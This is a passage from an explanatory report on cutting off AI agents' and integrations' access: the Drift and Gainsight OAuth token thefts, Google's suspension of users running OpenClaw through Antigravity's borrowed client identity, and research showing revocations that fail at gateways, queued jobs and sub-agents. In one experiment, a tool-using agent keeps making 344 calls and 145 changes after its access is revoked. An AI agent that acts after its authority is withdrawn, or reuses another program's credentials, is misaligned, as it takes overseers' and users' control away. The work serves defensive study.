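Salesloft replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services as an OAuth client, and reported that this invalidated all affected OAuth tokens. It could not do the same for API keys, and taking Drift offline would not cancel a key that the intruder had already copied. Each customer had to find its integrations in Drift's settings, then revoke the old key at each outside service and create a new one.

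Some customers cut off access themselves rather than rely on the central revocation. On 25 August, Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account, revoked Drift's client identifier and secrets, and removed all of Salesloft's software and browser extensions from its systems. It wanted to prevent the attacker from returning through reused tokens or open sessions. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) says the security company, also a victim, disconnected the vendor from its Salesforce environment as soon as it learned of the incident.

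### Secrets inside the stolen data

Revoking the tokens did not recover the copied records or disable any credentials inside them. Support cases are likely to contain credentials because customers sometimes paste keys or logs into them. Cloudflare does not ask customers for secrets in support cases, but it found 104 of its own API tokens when it searched the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity associated with them.

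Cloudflare replaced those tokens between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the theft. Until then, anyone holding a token that was still valid could use it to access a Cloudflare customer's account, because revoking Drift's access to Salesforce did not invalidate the tokens.

Cloudflare could replace those tokens because it had issued them, but not a database password or another company's key that a customer had pasted into a ticket. It therefore told customers to treat anything they had shared that way as compromised. They received formal notice on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

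The intruder may have tried such a secret early in the campaign. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce data, they tested an API token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but says it may have come from another Drift customer. If so, the intruder was already using data stolen from one company to try to get into another.

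Cloudflare disconnected every outside integration from its Salesforce environment, not just the Drift chatbot, then restored them one at a time with new secrets, which it now replaces weekly. Larsen and colleagues advised affected organisations to search their Salesforce records for terms such as "password" and "secret", revoke any credentials they found, and check whether the intruder had used them.

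A legitimate client can also keep copies of data it has already retrieved. After Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's other products, Salesloft assured customers that its AI agents would keep working with the data from the last synchronisation.

### Customers who had not been attacked

The revocation on 20 August disconnected every customer that used Drift with Salesforce, including those whose data the intruder had never accessed. The case for disconnecting them all was still strong, because the intruder had obtained tokens from a system that held them for many customers. If Salesloft had cancelled only the tokens it knew the intruder had used, any others the intruder had copied would still have worked. An administrator could reconnect in a few minutes, so the revocation caused unaffected customers little inconvenience.

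The later measures disrupted customers' work more. On 28 August, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that it had disabled all integrations with Salesloft's technologies as a precaution. Salesloft's log of the interruption, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), reported no evidence that these integrations were compromised. Customers could still make calls, send emails and book meetings in Salesloft, but new activity didn't appear in Salesforce, updates to records no longer passed between the two systems, and Salesloft's tools for deals and forecasts were unavailable.

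Salesforce restored these connections on 7 September but kept Drift disabled, according to Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Each customer then had to reconcile records that had diverged over ten days before synchronisation could resume. Drift's chatbot was missing from all customers' websites from 5 to 16 September, and some Drift integrations took longer to return.

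Mandiant eventually found only limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft application and confirmed that it was technically separate from Drift. With hindsight, Salesforce could have left Salesloft's other products connected. Ten days of stale sales records still seems acceptable, because on 28 August nobody had confirmed that separation and Google had just shown that the incident was wider than first reported.

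Companies that had never linked Drift directly to Salesforce also had to respond. The security company Sophos (2025), for example, replaced all its Drift-related secrets, revoked the associated permissions and asked its suppliers whether the incident affected them.

Salesforce might have stopped the intruder without disconnecting anyone by accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's network addresses. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known set of addresses, and the intruder's logins to Cloudflare's data came from others, so this restriction would have blocked them. However, an intruder inside Drift's own cloud environment might have been able to send requests from an approved address.

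### Old tokens at Gainsight

Three months later, on 19 November 2025, Salesforce noticed unusual requests that used tokens issued to Gainsight, a company whose customer management software connects to Salesforce. It revoked all the integration's active tokens that day, as it had with Drift. According to TechRadar, a member of the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into Gainsight using secrets stolen in the Drift incident.

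The investigation did not establish that connection. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, reported that investigators could not identify the source of the 285 tokens in a file that the supposed attackers sent to Mandiant. The oldest token dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023, two years before the Drift thefts. The attackers had tested about 250 tokens in October and used the ones that still worked in November. The link to the Drift thieves is also uncertain, since Google's analyst told Krebs on Security in September that no compelling evidence tied those thieves to ShinyHunters.

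The Gainsight tokens could remain valid until somebody revoked or replaced them. Mandiant received the file of 285 on 20 November, a day after Salesforce revoked everything. If Salesforce had waited for a list of stolen tokens so it could spare the other customers, the attackers would have had another day to use the tokens.

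## Google's cut-off of OpenClaw users in February 2026

In February 2026, Google set out to stop people from running OpenClaw, a third-party AI agent, through the login for Google's own product Antigravity. OpenClaw's tokens identified it as Antigravity, so Google suspended the users, who lost access to Antigravity as well. Salesforce had been able to disconnect Drift without interrupting employees' work because Drift had tokens that identified it as Drift.

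### A login that belonged to Antigravity

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, manage email and browse the web. The user chooses which AI model to connect to it. Antigravity is Google's tool for writing software with AI agents, and Google's paid AI plans include an allowance for using models through it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some subscribers, including people on the $250-a-month AI Ultra plan, connected OpenClaw to that allowance.

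They did this with an optional plugin, whose code is visible in OpenClaw's *refactor!: remove google-antigravity provider support*, the change that later deleted it. The plugin followed the usual OAuth steps and opened Google's real sign-in page, but it presented a Google client identifier built into its own code. Once the user approved, OpenClaw collected the tokens on the user's machine and used them to call Google's servers for coding assistants.

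The authorization server identified the program asking for permission as Antigravity. In the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a user reported later undoing the connection by removing "Antigravity" from the account's connected apps.

OpenClaw had used another program's client identity. OAuth clients can authenticate themselves with a secret, but a secret inside software that people install on their own computers is easy to copy. The plugin contained both the client identifier and a secret. Another user in the thread pointed out that Google publishes the equivalent details for Gemini CLI, its command-line program for the same models, in the program's source code. OpenClaw also offered a login that used those details.

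### From the first errors to the restoration

Paying subscribers began reporting errors around 12 to 14 February, according to PiunikaWeb. Google's servers returned error 403, which means the server understood the request but refused it. The message read "This service has been disabled in this account for violation of Terms of Service".

Khoshbahar wrote in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that their account had been restricted for three days without any notice, and that the only recent change was connecting Gemini models through OpenClaw. Someone replied with a recommendation to file a report from inside the Antigravity app, which Khoshbahar could no longer access. Another user quoted an email in which Google support said the violation was using "Antigravity servers to power a non-Antigravity product". Support cited a "zero tolerance policy" and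 said it could not reverse the suspension.

Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, publicly explained Google's action in a post that Halder's *Google takes action against Antigravity users amid OpenClaw concerns* dates to Sunday 22 February. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* quotes the post in full. Mohan wrote that a surge of "malicious usage" had "tremendously degraded the quality of service for our users" and that Google had needed a quick way to shut off the people responsible. He acknowledged that some hadn't known they were breaking the terms and promised them a way to regain access. In a later clarification reported by PiunikaWeb, he said Google had blocked accounts where most activity came from outside the product, in many cases over 90%.

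That figure is a share of each account's activity, so it doesn't measure how much load each person caused. A subscriber who never opened Antigravity and made two calls from another tool would score 100%. One user in Khoshbahar's thread reported losing access after calling Gemini twice from another agent program.

On 27 February, Google reversed the suspensions. *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which welcomed back everyone whose Antigravity account Google had restricted for using third-party tools. A notice on the forum described a "system-wide automated unban", and several users confirmed that their access had returned. The first users to lose access had been without it for about two weeks.

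The rule stayed in force, and new suspensions followed. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, users reported losing access after the unban notice. *Request for Account Review*, a forum post, describes a "silent ban" in mid-April after the poster tested OpenCode, another open-source coding agent.

One of the users suspended after the notice had switched OpenClaw to Kimi, another company's model, but the agent fell back to an Antigravity login left over from an old test. A second user reported the same silent fallback. Neither had meant to use Antigravity. Both had forgotten this residual access and discovered it when Google suspended them.

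### What users lost, and what they say they lost

Google confirmed that users lost access to Antigravity. According to the support email, the suspension also covered Gemini CLI and anything else that used the same private interface, and many users reported losing both tools. Google's repeated statements that it had cut off only Antigravity were therefore slightly too narrow.

Some people also claimed to have lost Gmail or their whole Google account, but the evidence for this is thin. PiunikaWeb's first article stated as fact that users lost everything, including YouTube, but cited no case. Its next article included a screenshot of an email saying that Google had disabled a user's account for a policy violation, but the email didn't mention OpenClaw. DeepakNess found a person who reported losing a whole account after connecting Gmail to OpenClaw, but this person hadn't used the Antigravity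 login. None of the scopes the plugin requested covered Gmail, so its token couldn't have opened a mailbox.

The most detailed report of wider damage concerns Google Cloud, where companies rent computing and storage. A user in *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning* wrote that they had tested OpenClaw in a separate project and that Google froze every project in their account, including the backups. This is one person's report, and it involved OAuth access to the Gemini API, the paid interface for developers. The user did not mention Antigravity.

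Other first-hand reports fit Google's version. One user in *Account Restricted Without WARNING* lost access to Antigravity and Gemini CLI and wrote that "No other services were affected". Another user, in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, could still use Gemini on the web.

The claim still spread. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* repeats that the restrictions reached "broader Google accounts" in some cases. In RyanShook's *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access* (2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, several commenters flatly denied it, also without evidence. Google may well have disabled a few whole accounts in those weeks without explaining why, but no public evidence shows that the Antigravity suspension extended to whole accounts.

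OpenClaw lost one supplier of models. It kept running on the user's machine, with access to whatever files and mailboxes the user had given it, and could use another company's model. The cut-off was enough to protect Google's servers, which was Google's aim, but it would not have helped someone like Ruth, who needs to remove an agent's access to her mail.

### What Google could have switched off

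Google hasn't published the options it considered, so the comparison below is an inference from how OAuth works.

| Switch | Effect on OpenClaw | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the user's tokens | Stops until the user signs in again through the same client | The same user's Antigravity, if it relies on the same grant |
| Disable Antigravity's client | Stops for everyone, until OpenClaw copies the replacement identifier | Every Antigravity user, until they update |
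| Suspend the user's right to the service | Stops, even after a new sign-in | The same user's Antigravity and Gemini CLI |
| Refuse requests that don't look like Antigravity's | Stops, until OpenClaw imitates Antigravity better | Anyone whose genuine requests look unusual |

Cancelling tokens would have achieved little. A user could have signed in again within a minute, and Google would have issued new tokens because the request would again have appeared to come from Antigravity. Disabling the client would have interrupted the customers Google wanted to protect. The only other control that OAuth and accounts provide is the user's entitlement, the service's record that this person may use it.

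Users' reports suggest that Google did use that switch. *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users* describes a refusal immediately after the OAuth sign-in, so Google was still accepting the login and then refusing the service. One user in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE* revoked every connected app after the error appeared and still had to appeal. In *OAuth Suspension on Healthy Account*, a user reports that support called the account active and healthy while a flag blocked its login for developer tools. That user's API key, a separate credential, still worked.

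The last row of the table is the real alternative. Anthropic had done this weeks earlier, using what VentureBeat calls "client fingerprinting" to keep outside tools from using Claude Code subscriptions. Mohan gave a percentage for outside traffic, so Google must have had some way to recognise it. If Google could recognise each request as it arrived, it could have refused OpenClaw's requests without cutting off users' access to Antigravity. Google hasn't said whether it could do that or could only detect the pattern afterwards, across an account's whole activity.

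Recognising a program by its behaviour also produces mistakes. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a subscriber said they had never used an outside tool and blamed the suspension on working from four computers in turn. The subscriber said a Google engineer checked the logs and lifted the suspension, but the system then imposed it again. Two others said they had only installed extensions, one of them to track how much of the allowance was left. Nobody outside Google can check these stories, but such errors are to be expected when a service has to infer which program is calling it.

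### Google's case and the users' case

Google's case rests on its terms and on the load. An undated copy of Google's Antigravity terms forbids using the service with products Google doesn't provide, and gives "using OpenClaw with Antigravity OAuth" as an example. The allowance is also much cheaper than the same usage through the API. A commenter in RyanShook's discussion argued that a company may reasonably offer a steep discount for use only in its own products. Anyone who wants to run OpenClaw on Gemini can still pay for an API key.

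Users objected mostly to how Google enforced the rule. They had paid, some for a year in advance, and got no warning. Google Cloud support sent one user to support for Google One, the subscription service, which sent them back. *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)* argues that Google already had hourly and weekly limits and could have slowed heavy users down instead of banning them. Several people also dispute that the terms mentioned outside tools before the suspensions began, and the copy of the terms is undated, so it doesn't show whether they did.

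In *Account Suspended (403 ToS) due to OpenClaw usage*, a user describes seeing a "Sign in with Google" option in OpenClaw and mistakenly assuming that Google permitted its use. The assumption was reasonable, since the login page was a genuine Google page and some other model companies do allow this kind of login.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called the suspensions "Pretty draconian" in a post quoted by Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026). He had just joined OpenAI, and VentureBeat suggested that Google was also cutting off a tool linked to its main rival. That seems less likely to have been the original motive, because the first errors came before OpenAI announced his move on 15 February, and Google also suspended users of other tools.

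Google was entitled to enforce the condition, and it had reason to act fast because its servers were overloaded. Suspending paying customers without emailing them is harder to defend, particularly since Mohan conceded that some of them didn't know the rule. Google could have relieved the servers by slowing those accounts down while it sent warnings. That would also have slowed the users' own work in Antigravity, but they could have kept using it.

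### A credential of the agent's own

OpenClaw deleted the Antigravity plugin and pointed users to its Gemini CLI login instead. That login borrowed a different Google identity, and Google's suspensions already covered it. On 26 February, OpenClaw (2026) added a warning about account restrictions and made users confirm before continuing.

In its updated FAQ, Google recommends an API key for outside agents. A user can create a key for OpenClaw alone and delete it without affecting their access to Antigravity, and Google can block the key without suspending the person. According to a later reply on Google's forum to a developer called shindgew, an outside program may also start Google's own unmodified command-line tool on the user's machine, as long as it doesn't extract, store or forward the tokens. This keeps the tokens inside Google's tool, but Google's servers can still detect only that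 tool, so Google would have the same difficulty cutting off the outside program alone.

With OAuth, an agent's access can be revoked separately from its user's only if the agent's tokens carry its own client identity. If Google had registered OpenClaw as a client, Google could have blocked that client for everyone, or a user could have removed it from their linked apps, and Antigravity would have kept working either way. The identity would still have needed protection, because OpenClaw's code is public and another agent could copy a shared identifier and secret from it as easily as OpenClaw copied Antigravity's.

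## Revocations that do not reach every gateway or delegated task

If an agent has its own client identity, a service can cancel its access without affecting the user's. But the cancellation has to reach every server that accepts the agent's authority and stop any work the agent has delegated. Even if Ruth removed her agent's access at the mail service and the travel site this morning, a hotel booking it scheduled yesterday could still go through tomorrow.

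Researchers studied both problems in autumn 2026 on systems they built for the purpose. Their evidence shows how a revocation can fail, but not how often.

### Six stages between a revocation and its effect

A company that runs many agents may put gateways between the agents and their tools. A gateway is a server that decides whether to allow each call. If it keeps a local copy of an agent's permission, it must be notified when the permission ends.

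*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path of a revocation message into six stages. A transmitter sends the message, and one or more receivers collect it and pass it to the gateways they serve.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The authorization server has recorded the revocation | The transmitter may never send the message |
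| C1, queued | The transmitter has stored a signed message for sending | The receiver may be offline |
| C2, transport acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the message arrived | The receiver may lose it |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has checked the message and stored it | The gateways may not have heard |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every gateway has stored an instruction to refuse the agent and returned a receipt | A call may still have changed something |
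| C5, effect prevented | No revoked call has changed a file, a database or another tool during a set period | The agent may act later, or through a gateway missing from the list |

They count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it and C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on a list fixed in advance. The stages in between are only evidence of progress, because two runs can have identical records up to C3 and end differently. In the first, every gateway then refuses the agent. In the second, a receiver fails to pass the message to one gateway, which lets a call through. A program that reads only the records up to C3 must return the same result for both runs, so it either wrongly reports the second as complete or fails to confirm the first.

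A settings page that shows Ruth's agent as removed at 10:10 may be reporting no more than C0.

### A blocked path behind a successful delivery

Liu, Yu and Zhang tested the gap between C3 and C4 on 16 rented machines in one Amazon cloud region. Eight machines ran gateways. Receiver A served gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B served gateways 5 to 8. The other machines ran the two receivers; Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and its database; a program that sent calls; the file service and database service those calls acted on; and a controller that introduced the fault.

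The program sent 225 calls based on tasks from MCPMark, a public benchmark for agents that use tools through MCP. Each call would create one file or add one database row if a gateway allowed it. The researchers counted the files and rows created, so they didn't have to rely on the gateways' responses.

They ran 30 blocks, each with three phases:

1. **Normal delivery.** Keycloak ended a session and sent the revocation, both receivers passed it on, and the program sent all 225 calls.
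2. **Fault.** A firewall rule on receiver B's machine blocked its messages to the gateways. Everything else kept working, including the connection from Keycloak to receiver B.
3. **Recovery.** The controller removed the rule, receiver B passed on the revocation, and the program sent the calls again under new file and row names.

In half the blocks the normal phase came last, in case the order affected the result.

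With normal delivery, the gateways refused every call. Under the fault, receiver B still confirmed delivery and stored the message, but its four gateways never received it. They allowed 112 of the 225 calls in every block, and all 112 took effect. After recovery, the gateways again refused every call. The researchers repeated all 30 blocks on a second set of 16 machines and got the same counts, including 3,360 unauthorised files and rows in each set.

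The proportion, 49.78%, follows from how the program assigned the calls to the eight gateways in rotation. The 225 calls make 28 full rounds with one left over, so receiver B's four gateways got 4 × 28 = 112 calls and receiver A's got 113. If receiver B had served two gateways instead of four, the proportion would have been about a quarter. Liu and colleagues stress that the figure does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment shows that a sender can have an accurate report that delivery succeeded while half the gateways still accept calls from a revoked agent.

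The experiment also provides little evidence about selective revocation. Each revocation began with a logout, and an adapter the researchers wrote matched the ended session to the agent's permission. A person using that session would have had to sign in again.

Receivers can also fetch messages themselves, which is called polling. In a separate test, receiver B's gateway allowed calls until the receiver polled Keycloak, then refused all 225 later calls. But polling can't be relied on to repair a failed handover, because once a receiver acknowledges a pushed message, Keycloak treats it as delivered and leaves nothing to fetch.

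### An agent that chose its own next call

Unlike a fixed list of calls, an agent might respond to a refusal by retrying, switching tools or giving up. Liu and colleagues therefore ran MCPMark's own agent, unmodified, on ten file and database tasks using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They revoked the agent's access after its first tool call had finished but before it saw the result, and ran each task twice with normal enforcement and twice under the fault.

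| | Normal enforcement | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one later call | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

The agent made fewer calls under normal enforcement, probably because it tended to give up when the gateways refused it. So the gap between 31 and 344 reflects how the agent reacted as well as what the fault did. The count of 145 effects also excludes calls that only read data, which is reasonable for a test of changes to files, but in Ruth's mailbox a single read could itself be harmful.

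The agent was weak. Only 4 of the 60 runs in the main comparison passed the benchmark's check for a completed task, and those 60 included runs with no revocation. The experiment shows that an agent making its own choices can exploit a missed revocation without special effort, but not how a more capable agent would respond to a refusal.

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that applies their definition of completion, and tested it on eight scenarios, only one of which was really complete. A rule that accepted storage at the receiver as proof wrongly reported completion in the other seven. A rule that required receipts from every gateway was still wrong in five, for example because a call had already taken effect. The monitor made no errors, but the researchers had written both the scenarios and the definition. If a call gets through, the monitor still counts it as a violation even when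 a receipt arrives later, a rule that would be worth copying anywhere.

### Work that continues after the agent stops

A company can list its gateways, but the tasks an agent has delegated are harder to find because the agent may have given them to a sub-agent, queued them for another program, or scheduled them for later.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop don't settle the matter:

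- A confirmed cancellation means that a service accepted the request to cancel. The underlying work may continue.
- When a process exits, one program has ended. Its sub-agents and scheduled jobs may be running elsewhere.
- Revoking a token may leave other credentials obtained with it working, and a service may already have accepted a job that never needs the token again.

Some kinds of token make the second and third problems worse. South describes formats that let an agent make a more restricted copy of its token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may have no record of the copy. If Ruth revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear way to pass the revocation immediately down a chain of such copies. South called this problem "largely unsolved" in 2025.

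### One worker with two sources of authority

Zhu and Wang illustrate the difficulty with a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for others. The worker gets authority from two roots, the original grants from which all permissions below them derive. In Ruth's case, one root could be her grant to her travel agent and the other a colleague's grant to his, with both agents using the same booking worker.

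Ruth's agent reserves a hotel room and queues a message for a background worker to confirm the reservation later. Ruth then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. All three steps succeed, but the message remains in the queue, so the worker can still confirm the reservation.

Deleting the worker would prevent the booking, but it would also stop the colleague's jobs, which he has every right to continue. If the worker instead stays because the colleague still authorises it, it might use his authority to confirm Ruth's room, although he never approved her booking.

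Zhu and Wang's answer is to record which root each piece of work relies on, and then proceed in four steps:

1. **Cut.** The issuer retires Ruth's grant, so that nobody can create or extend authority under it.
2. **Fence.** Each service that could produce an effect installs a rule refusing any work that relies on the retired grant.
3. **Account.** The services report their queued jobs, the messages between them, and anything they accepted before the fence went up.
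4. **Decide.** A verifier declares that no authority from the retired grant remains, that some does, or that the evidence doesn't settle it.

The third step has to include messages in transit, because two services can both have empty queues while a message is traveling between them.

A job may switch from Ruth's grant to her colleague's only after a new decision that his grant alone is enough for exactly that job. If the job needed both people's approval from the start, it ends when Ruth's is revoked.

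They tested a prototype on 17 cases. In two, the controller only cancelled the task, and an already scheduled job still took effect after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. In another, the controller retired the grant but installed no fence, and the job still took effect. In two further cases, it retired the grant and installed a fence, and the service refused the same job. The fence also held after a restart and against a process with an outdated copy of the records. The other cases covered situations such as shared authority, missing evidence and messages in transit.

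All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang had predicted, and a separate checking program rejected 44 records that they had deliberately falsified. However, they designed the protocol, the cases and the checker themselves. The tests contacted no outside provider, and the "effects" were harmless entries in a local ledger. The tests are good evidence that retiring a grant isn't enough to stop work already under way and that a fence at the point of action can stop it, but they don't show whether hotels, mail services or commercial queues offer such a fence.

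### How far the proposed remedies reach

The most direct proposal for sub-agents is cascade revocation, in which revoking an agent also revokes the agents below it. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) describes one version. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that maintains the OAuth standards. An administrator sends the authorization server an agent's identifier, a reason and a depth, where 0 revokes only that agent and −1 revokes all of its descendants too. The server replies with the agents it revoked, the number of tokens revoked and any failures. In the draft's example, one request revokes an agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens.

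That is far more informative than OAuth's standard success code. But neither setting suits the shared booking worker. A depth of 0 leaves the worker running Ruth's job, while a depth of −1 could end the authority it gets from her colleague as well as from Ruth. The draft has no rule for sub-agents with two parents. It also doesn't require receipts from gateways before the server reports the revocation as "completed".

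Two of the researchers behind the gateway experiment have worked on a more precise target. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, revoke a single delegation link instead of an agent and everything below it. They treat the delegations as a network *G*, where reach(*G*) is the set of agents that an unbroken chain of links connects to a root. If somebody withdraws link *e*, then

agents to cut off = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

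Suppose Ruth's travel agent and mail agent both use a calendar helper, and she withdraws only the travel agent's link to it. The helper keeps its access because the mail agent still connects it to Ruth. If the revocation had cascaded to everything downstream of the withdrawn link, the helper would have been disabled.

The server has to calculate the combined effect of simultaneous withdrawals. If Ruth withdraws both links and the server checks each withdrawal separately, it will find the helper still connected through the other link each time, so the helper stays active with no authority left. On randomly generated networks, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled cases.

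In 320 test withdrawals where a shared agent had a second source of authority, VERA's rule always preserved the agent and a full cascade always removed it. Those results follow from the definitions, so they mainly confirm that the software applies the rule correctly. The 47 workflow diagrams that the researchers extracted from 28 outside applications are more informative about real systems. Of these, 31 contained a step with more than one parent. A shared step isn't necessarily a shared grant of authority, but the finding suggests that agents with several parents are not rare.

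VERA treats any one source of authority as enough, so it would give the wrong answer for a job that needs two approvals. It also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems. Zhu and Wang point out that it doesn't handle jobs an agent has already sent out.

Shared Signals, the OpenID Foundation framework that Keycloak used in the gateway experiment, lets services send each other security events. It can carry a revocation decision between organisations in near real time, but the experiment shows that a receiver can accept the event and fail to act on it. Keycloak sent a session-ended event, which would affect Ruth as well as her agent, as would the account-level events that trigger Microsoft's fast revocation. South also mentions OpenID Provider Commands, which have the same drawback because they let an identity provider order a service to end a particular user account's session.

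Liu, Yu and Zhang compared several ways of delivering revocations in a model with 1,000 gateways. When they blocked the operator's messages to a fifth of the gateways, a revocation sent over an event stream like Shared Signals reached only 80% of them. Adding a second route, which let gateways get the revocation from each other or from a shared log, brought it to every gateway, with an average of 0.9 unauthorised calls per gateway. Having every gateway check a log regularly also reached them all, but allowed about 51 unauthorised calls per gateway. With half the gateways blocked, the second route still kept unauthorised calls low but exceeded the message limit the researchers had set in advance. A backup route seems worth having for agents that can do serious damage, though a model can't show what resources it would need on a real network.

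Global Token Revocation, another Internet-Draft, distinguishes a successful request from a completed revocation and lets the issuer send a notice of completion. According to Liu, Yu and Zhang, completion covers the issuer's tokens and requiring the user to sign in again, and gateways and tools do not have to confirm it. An administrator would learn more from the notice than from a success code alone, but it would not have revealed the fault at receiver B. The requirement to sign in again also suggests that the draft is meant for securing a whole account rather than removing one agent.

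The use limits that South suggests work even if a revocation message never arrives. Parakhin (2026) shows in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that if a credential allows *n* uses and the agent has made *k* of them when Ruth revokes its access, it can make at most *n* − *k* more calls. In a simulation of an agent making 100 calls per time step, the agent could make 6,000 calls after revocation if its credential expired after 60 steps, 500 if the revocation message took five steps to arrive, and 50 if the credential was limited to 50 uses.

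The simulation mostly repeats the arithmetic of its assumptions. That arithmetic is right for a single credential but not for a delegation chain, where ten sub-agents with 50 uses each could make 500 calls together. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the same problem with purchases, where two agents that may each buy one item can buy two even if the user wanted only one. In their solution, each agent reserves its part of the total from a shared record before acting. This keeps the agents within the total, but every agent has to contact the record, so some of the dependence on communication returns.

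| Remedy | What it covers | What it leaves open | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade revocation | An agent and its sub-agents, to a chosen depth | Sub-agents with other sources of authority; enforcement at gateways | Individual draft from April, due to expire on 29 October; its security section reads "TBD" |
| Global Token Revocation | Tokens at the issuer, with an optional completion notice | Gateways, tools and delegated jobs | Draft from February |
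| Shared Signals | Delivery of security events between services | Whether the receiver acts, and whether the event singles out the agent | OpenID Foundation specification; experimental feature in Keycloak |
| VERA | Agents that depended on a withdrawn link | Delivery, queued jobs and joint approvals | Research prototype |
| Use-limited credentials | The number of calls after a missed revocation | Calls within the limit; totals across sub-agents | Proposal tested in simulation |
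| Cut and fence | Queued, scheduled and delegated work | Services without a fence; effects accepted before it | Research prototype with 17 local tests |

An operator could, for example, use VERA's rule to choose whom to cut off, Shared Signals to send the decision, and a use limit in case the message gets lost, but none of these papers tests that combination. For now, the use limit looks like the most practical precaution, because it needs only the issuer and the servers that count the calls. Those servers would have to share one count, since eight gateways that each allowed 50 calls would allow 400 in total.

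### Services that are unreachable or opaque

A revocation message can't reach a disconnected gateway, so the operator has to decide beforehand what the gateway does when it loses contact. It can keep accepting the agent until the permission expires or the uses run out, or it can refuse calls that it can't check. In Liu, Yu and Zhang's model, when the fault affected a fifth of the gateways, refusing unchecked calls blocked a fifth of legitimate use. That would be a small loss for Ruth's mail, where an agent can wait ten minutes, but it might be too much for an agent that keeps a factory or a hospital system running.

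An opaque service answers messages but gives no reliable way to list pending jobs, block them or confirm that they have ended. Zhu and Wang prove that if the revoked authority could reach such a service, no outside observer can both avoid false declarations of completion and recognise every completed revocation, because the evidence can look the same whether or not the revocation is complete. The only safe verdict is "indeterminate", however long the observer waits, unless the service enforces a verifiable expiry time.

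Zhou and Zhang explain that the hard cases are requests a service has accepted but not finished, because stopping them requires the service's help. Even when it cooperates, the service can prevent only what hasn't happened yet.

Suppose the travel agent asked a hotel to book a room and the connection timed out before the hotel replied. Revoking the agent stops it from trying again, but doesn't reveal whether the first request succeeded. If Ruth assumes it failed and books the room herself, she may pay twice. She has to ask the hotel about the original request, and until it answers, she should assume she may already have a room.

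## Cutting off an agent that uses its user's session or password

A gateway can refuse an agent's calls only if something in the calls identifies the agent. When an agent works in its user's session or signs in with the user's password, its requests identify only the user. The service or the user can still end sessions, but whether this cuts off only the agent depends on how many sessions the service has on record and whether the agent can open another.

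### One session or two

Ruth's session cookie holds a random identifier that lets the travel site find its record of her session. An agent can make use of such a record in three ways:

- It can run in Ruth's own browser, as an extension or a built-in assistant, and click through pages where she is already signed in. The server has one record, and every request comes from one machine.
- It can run in a remote browser to which a program has copied Ruth's session cookie. Requests arrive from two places but carry the same identifier, so the server usually still has one record.
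- It can fill in the sign-in form with Ruth's password, in a browser of its own. The server then creates a second record, also in Ruth's name, with a different identifier.

The table shows what Ruth can achieve in each case, assuming that the site cancels the session on its server when someone signs out and that the agent keeps any cookie or password it already has.

| What Ruth does | Agent in her own browser | Cookie copied to a remote browser | Agent signed in with her password |
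|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent on her laptop | Agent stops; Ruth stays in | Remote browser may carry on; Ruth stays in | Agent stops if it runs there, but its session stays open; Ruth stays in |
| Signs out on her laptop | Both out until Ruth signs in there again | Both out; only Ruth can return | Only Ruth is out |
| Ends the agent's entry in a list of sessions | It has no entry of its own | It usually has no entry of its own | Only the agent is out, until it signs in again |
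| Signs out all other sessions, from her laptop | Both stay in | Both usually stay in | Agent out until it signs in again; Ruth stays in on the laptop |
| Signs out everywhere | Both out until Ruth signs in there again | Both out; only Ruth can return | Both out; both can return |
| Changes the password, and the site leaves sessions open | Both stay in | Both stay in | Both stay in, but the agent can't open a new session |
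| Changes the password, and the site ends all sessions | Both out until Ruth signs in there again | Both out; only Ruth can return | Both out; only Ruth can return |

### An agent in the user's own browser

The travel site can't cut off an agent in Ruth's browser without cutting her off too, but Ruth can do it in a few seconds by removing the extension, and she stays signed in. This is enough only if the software really stops and the session cookie never left her laptop. If the extension could read cookies and sent that one to its operator, she also has to invalidate the copy.

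If Ruth no longer trusts the browser, she can work from another device. Suppose she is also signed in on her phone, and the site keeps a separate record for each device. She can end the laptop's session from the phone and manage her flight there. This cuts off the agent's access, though Ruth has to do without the laptop's browser for a while.

She should remove the extension before she signs in on the laptop again, or the agent will get the new session too. If the browser fills in saved passwords, an agent that can click the sign-in button may be able to open a session without her.

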